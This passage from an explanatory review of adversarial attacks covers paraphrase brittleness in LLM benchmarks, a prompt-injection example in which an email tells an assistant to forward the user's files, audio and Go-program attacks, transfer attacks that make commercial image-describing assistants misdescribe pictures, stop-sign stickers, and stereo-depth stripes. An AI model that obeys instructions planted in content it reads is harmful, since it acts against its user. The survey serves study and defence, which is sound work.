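Memorization could also explain part of the drop in scores on reworded questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and only one did better. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions. If wording affected answers at random, about as many models should improve as get worse. But a model that saw the original questions during training would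 have an advantage only on the original wording.

### Readable instructions from the wrong source

Prompt injection also uses text to make a model misbehave, but it is a different problem. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's files. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards them.

A person would understand the sentence the same way but would know that the sender has no authority to give that order. The failure is about whose instructions the model follows, not which texts it treats as similar. An attacker can combine the two problems by hiding an instruction in characters that people can't see. Drawing the text as an image and reading it back would remove the hidden characters, but not an instruction written in visible text.

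### Speech recognition

Sound is much more like images than text is, because a digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second, and an attacker can change every one of them slightly. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. They chose ten wrong phrases at random for each of 100 recordings. For each phrase, they used a gradient search to look for the quietest perturbation that would make the network transcribe the recording as exactly that phrase.

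It succeeded in all 1,000 cases. Carlini and Wagner measured the loudness of a perturbation δ relative to the recording x in decibels:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

The average perturbation was −31 decibels, so the largest change was about 2.8% of the recording's peak, which is proportionally close to the standard limit of 8/255 for images. The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence and, with a louder perturbation of −20 decibels, transcribe classical music as speech.

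These attacks required full access to the network, and the altered recordings went into it directly as files. According to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), most of the attacks stopped working after random noise too faint to hear was added. An attack counted as a failure if even one letter of the target phrase was wrong, so failure did not necessarily mean that the network produced the correct transcription.

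Carlini and Wagner described their perturbations as nearly inaudible, but Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) say in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily notice the perturbations used until then. The size of the largest change is a poor guide to what people hear, just as L∞ is a poor guide to what they see. Qin and colleagues instead used auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, and concentrated the perturbation where the speech would cover it. A study with listeners confirmed that the perturbations were effectively imperceptible, and the attack still made the system transcribe every full sentence the researchers chose.

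Speech recognisers show excess sensitivity, much as image networks do. They also show excess invariance. Feather and colleagues found metamers that the networks treated as equivalent to speech but that sounded like noise to people. The linear argument, that many small changes can add up to a large change in the output, applies here too, since a five-second recording gives an attacker 80,000 values to adjust.

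### What counts as similar on a Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo using only legal moves.

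The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. An early version led KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computers. After the researchers blocked this strategy, training produced another. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo fails to protect it.

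Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Human experts can learn the ring strategy and use it to consistently beat KataGo and other leading Go programs.

Two Go positions count as similar to people only if people would see the same problem in both and respond in the same way. Changing a single stone can decide whether a group lives or dies, so two nearly identical boards may need different moves. An adversarial position therefore can't be defined as a small change to a normal one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) uses a related standard, calling a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a person would not commit.

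Go has an advantage over photographs as a test because the rules decide who has won. When KataGo treats a doomed ring of stones like a safe group, it is wrong regardless of what people think. The mistake resembles excess invariance.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. Later versions defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat them. The team also tried its own defence, alternately training KataGo and an adversary to beat each other over nine rounds.

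The table shows how often various adversaries won. KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and "visits" measures how much it explores. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version with 4,096 visits was already much stronger than the best human players.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing trick blocked | 4,096 | 95.7% |
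| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The rows differ in both the amount of exploration and the adversary's training, so they don't measure exactly how much each defence helped. The defences made attacks harder, particularly when KataGo explored more, but the newly trained adversary in the last row used less than 5% as much computation as the version it beat.

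Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring strategy that changed the ring's size, its shape or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to people and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop. The defended program could handle one form and still lose to another, which resembles excess sensitivity.

A third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that program too, so convolution can't be the sole cause. The linear argument doesn't obviously explain these attacks, because the adversary can't make many tiny changes at once. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is how these programs train. A program that plays only against itself may rarely meet the positions it misjudges, because its opponent misjudges them too. If so, KataGo would need more varied opponents and a way to learn the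 general idea of a ring from the examples it gets.

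## Physical and deployed systems: how easily the gap is used

In laboratory attacks, the researcher usually has the network's weights, sets the exact value of every pixel and can keep trying until an attack works. Someone attacking a deployed product may never have seen the model inside it, and has to get the altered input to that model intact, perhaps through a camera on a moving car. A model can therefore have adversarial examples close to every input and still be hard to attack in practice.

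### What different kinds of access allow

An attacker with full access to a model, which anyone has if its weights are public, can run projected gradient descent on it. Twenty steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255 take seconds at most for one photograph and usually fool a network with ordinary training.

Often an attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker could estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time, but each step would take about 150,000 queries for a photograph of the usual ImageNet size. If the model gives only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the desired label and use binary search to find where the label changes between that image and the original photograph. Ten queries locate this point on the decision boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker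 then tries small sideways moves to find a point on the boundary closer to the original, and repeats the process.

A content filter might block an account after a few forbidden uploads, so *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) counts the queries that the system flags instead of the total. In the halving search, about five of the ten queries would land on the forbidden side. An attacker who instead starts from a harmless image and moves in a thousand small steps needs up to a hundred times as many queries, but only the last one gets flagged. The paper introduces attacks that similarly use more queries in total so that fewer are flagged.

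An attacker's expertise can replace much of the search for an input that fools the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work.

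An attacker who can't query the target can design the perturbation on a similar model (a surrogate) and hope that it also fools the target. *RobustBlack* (2024) tried eleven attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 without using its weights, and their success rates ranged from 8.9% to 99.95%. *attacks that matter* (2021), a talk by Nicholas Carlini, lists further obstacles in real products, including limited queries, an unknown network design and unknown image processing, such as resizing, before the picture reaches the network.

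### Commercial models that describe images

Chat assistants that accept pictures are convenient targets for transfer attacks because the attacker can upload a file. M-Attack alters a picture so that a commercial model describes something the attacker has chosen. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced the method, claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one of its comparisons, however, the rate was 85% for GPT-4o, 76% for Gemini 2.0 and only 17% for Claude 3.5.

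*DarkLLM* (2026) ran M-Attack with a single surrogate model. The attack succeeded on 65% of images against GPT-4o, 66% against GPT-4.1, 53% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% against Gemini 3 Flash and 34% against GPT-5-mini. The newer models were harder to fool, but an attacker who can try several images does not need a high success rate.

The rates also depend on what counts as success. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports a 67.71% success rate against Claude 3.5, four times M-Attack's 17%. But it counts an attack as successful when the model's caption fits the picture poorly, as measured by CLIP, which is much easier to achieve than making the model describe a chosen object.

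According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), direct transfer works less well against commercial models because they differ more from the surrogates. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore combined several surrogates and varied the input at random during the search.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) submitted altered pictures to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser pages. All three described an altered panda as a dog and an altered pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how often such attacks work, but they show that the perturbations can survive whatever processing is applied to uploaded pictures.

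### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who alters a physical object cannot control individual pixel values. The camera's distance and angle change, the light varies, and a printer reproduces colours imperfectly. A change of 8/255 might not register on the camera's sensor.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by making the change large but unremarkable. They designed black and white stickers that look like graffiti, and chose the pattern δ by minimising

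$$\lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the average loss for the wrong label y\*, such as "Speed Limit 45", over many pictures x_i of the sign. These include photographs taken from different positions and in different light, and versions with artificially changed brightness and framing. T_i shifts and turns the stickers to match the sign in each picture. The mask M confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign, because an attacker can't alter the background. The first term limits the size of the change, and NPS, the "non-printability score", penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

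They tested the stickers on two sign classifiers they had built, with full access to the weights. One used American signs and the other mainly German ones. The tests covered 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The best stickers made the American classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from every position, and similar stickers made the German one label it "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of them. At an angle of 15 degrees, the stickers for the German classifier failed at 10 and 15 feet but worked at 20 feet, so the effect did not simply fade with distance.

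The researchers then filmed the signs with a phone from a car travelling at up to 20 mph. The stickers produced the intended label in 84.8% of the sampled frames with the American classifier and 87.5% with the German one.

However, Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the picture as it had when they designed the stickers. With less precise cropping, the average rate for the intended label fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifier still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time. A car has to find the sign in the whole scene before classifying it, and its manufacturer doesn't publish the model's weights.

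### The same kind of attack on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that attacked KataGo, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the American market. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, giving five combinations of car and sign.

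They used three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector: a version of Eykholt and colleagues' RP2, and later methods by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). They designed each attack on two surrogate detectors and ran each of the resulting 30 tests three times on the roof of a car park.

In 28 of the 30 tests, the car recognised the sign on every run. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, the attack succeeded on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%. Those papers' figures also predicted poorly which method would work. Jia and colleagues had reported the highest transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unidentified commercial car, but their method failed in all ten tests. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, and was one of the two that succeeded.

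One car model was vulnerable despite the low average. An attacker who owned that model could have tried all six stop-sign patterns and found two that worked every time, while none of the six would have worked on the other three cars.

### Memory, distance and speed

This may be partly because cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, because the car will keep the sign in memory if it detects it even once. Making a car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, since the attack only has to work once.

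Suppose the car has m separate chances to recognise a sign and an attack succeeds with probability f each time. The chances of success are then

$$f^{\,m}\ \text{ for hiding a sign,}\qquad 1-(1-f)^m\ \text{ for adding a false one.}$$

With f at 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to estimate how often each hiding attack would work against a car with such a memory. The table gives success rates for printed stop signs and detectors whose weights the attacker knows.

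| Distance from the sign | RP2 | Zhao and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

Each of the three methods works poorly at some distances. RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the detector usually finds it at 5 to 10 metres.

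When the researchers transferred the attacks to six other detectors, the average success rate was 39.1% for single frames and 12.6% after allowing for memory. For Zhao and colleagues' false signs, the estimate with memory was 64.2%. The tests on real cars covered only hidden signs, so they provide little evidence about false ones.

Memory can't explain the differences between the cars. The one car that did not keep signs in memory still recognised every altered stop sign, while the car that the attacks fooled did keep them. Wang and colleagues could not examine the software and did not determine the cause. The successful attacks may have exploited an older or more cautious detector.

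The tests could also underestimate the risk at normal speeds, because the researchers drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed, a car has about 22 seconds to recognise a sign 50 metres away, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the sign would stay hidden throughout the approach 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

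Lighting was the hardest condition to study. Eykholt and colleagues did not control it. Wang and colleagues tested only on sunny afternoons, so their results don't cover night, rain or low sun. They measured the light to keep it nearly constant, and they limited each test to three runs partly because the light would have changed during a longer series.

### Stripes and distance

A simple, visible pattern can mislead a machine. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September press release from the University of Florida, describes how plain black and white stripes mislead systems that estimate distance with two cameras.

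A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two cameras' images, while a distant one appears in almost the same place. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of F pixels, an object that shifts by s pixels between the images is at a distance of

$$Z=\frac{F\,B}{s}.$$

To measure s, the system must find the same point in both images, which is difficult when the surface has a repeating pattern. Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, F is 1,000 pixels and a striped panel is 10 metres away. The true shift is 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, matching each stripe with its neighbour gives a shift of 20 or 40 pixels, so the panel seems to be 15 or 7.5 metres away.

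The Florida researchers, led by Sara Rampazzi, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can cause this error, and so can ordinary objects such as fences, without an attacker.

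People can see the stripes, but the stripes give them no information about how far away the vehicle is. This is still excess sensitivity, but a perturbation budget would not capture it, because the stripes change many pixel values by almost the full range. Conventional algorithms make the same mistake, so it is not purely a failure of learning. The researchers' defences therefore address the matching problem. They added software to the conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match, and they modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

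Earlier research had come close to the weakness that the press release calls "previously overlooked". In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that computer-designed repeated textures misled two-camera systems in digital tests but worked poorly as printed patches. Arranging the texture in stripes made the patches work in real scenes, including against a commercial Intel depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched for effective patterns without adjusting individual pixels, and tested printed patches 10 metres in front of a ground vehicle.

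Systems that judge distance from one camera have similar problems. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) summarises earlier attacks in which patches on a vehicle caused average errors of more than 6 metres and patterns covering a vehicle caused errors of more than 10 metres. Its own attack scratches the camera's lens, so it affects only that camera but needs physical access to it.

### Whether real attackers need any of this

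Many security specialists doubt that criminals use such methods. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rely on simple tactics, which is why companies have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations.

The researchers also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of the phishing pages in this group were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the other phishing pages and found tricks that had been known for decades.

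Attackers also have to defeat more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few messages reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom, and the final decision is delayed, so an attacker learns little from each attempt. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

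Network intrusion detectors are even harder to attack with gradients. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it, and the measurements it uses depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The most practical attack is to make simple changes blindly.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies an attack for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where it would matter. Stickers on a stop sign are a debatable example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it or take it down, which would affect every car and require no knowledge of neural networks. But people would notice a missing sign and might replace it quickly, while they might leave a sign with graffiti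 in place.

The evidence that attackers don't use gradients is weaker than it first appears. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who had searched effectively would have produced pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless, and nobody would have sent those to the experts. Incident reports have a similar limitation, because a car that misses an altered sign would look like one that made an ordinary mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim. The 2026 paper on intrusion detection repeats the claim but cites their work instead of reporting a new search.

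*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and found that some were carried out by academics against working products without malicious intent. Such cases are good evidence that deployed systems can fail, but not that criminals have a reason to attack them.

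Attackers can also search for adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. This would probably take more attempts, since the paper's experiments found that gradients are good at identifying the bytes that matter most. The decades-old phishing tricks need even less calculation. When they work, they change the detector's answer but not what the victim sees, which is also how misspelt words got spam past filters in 2004.
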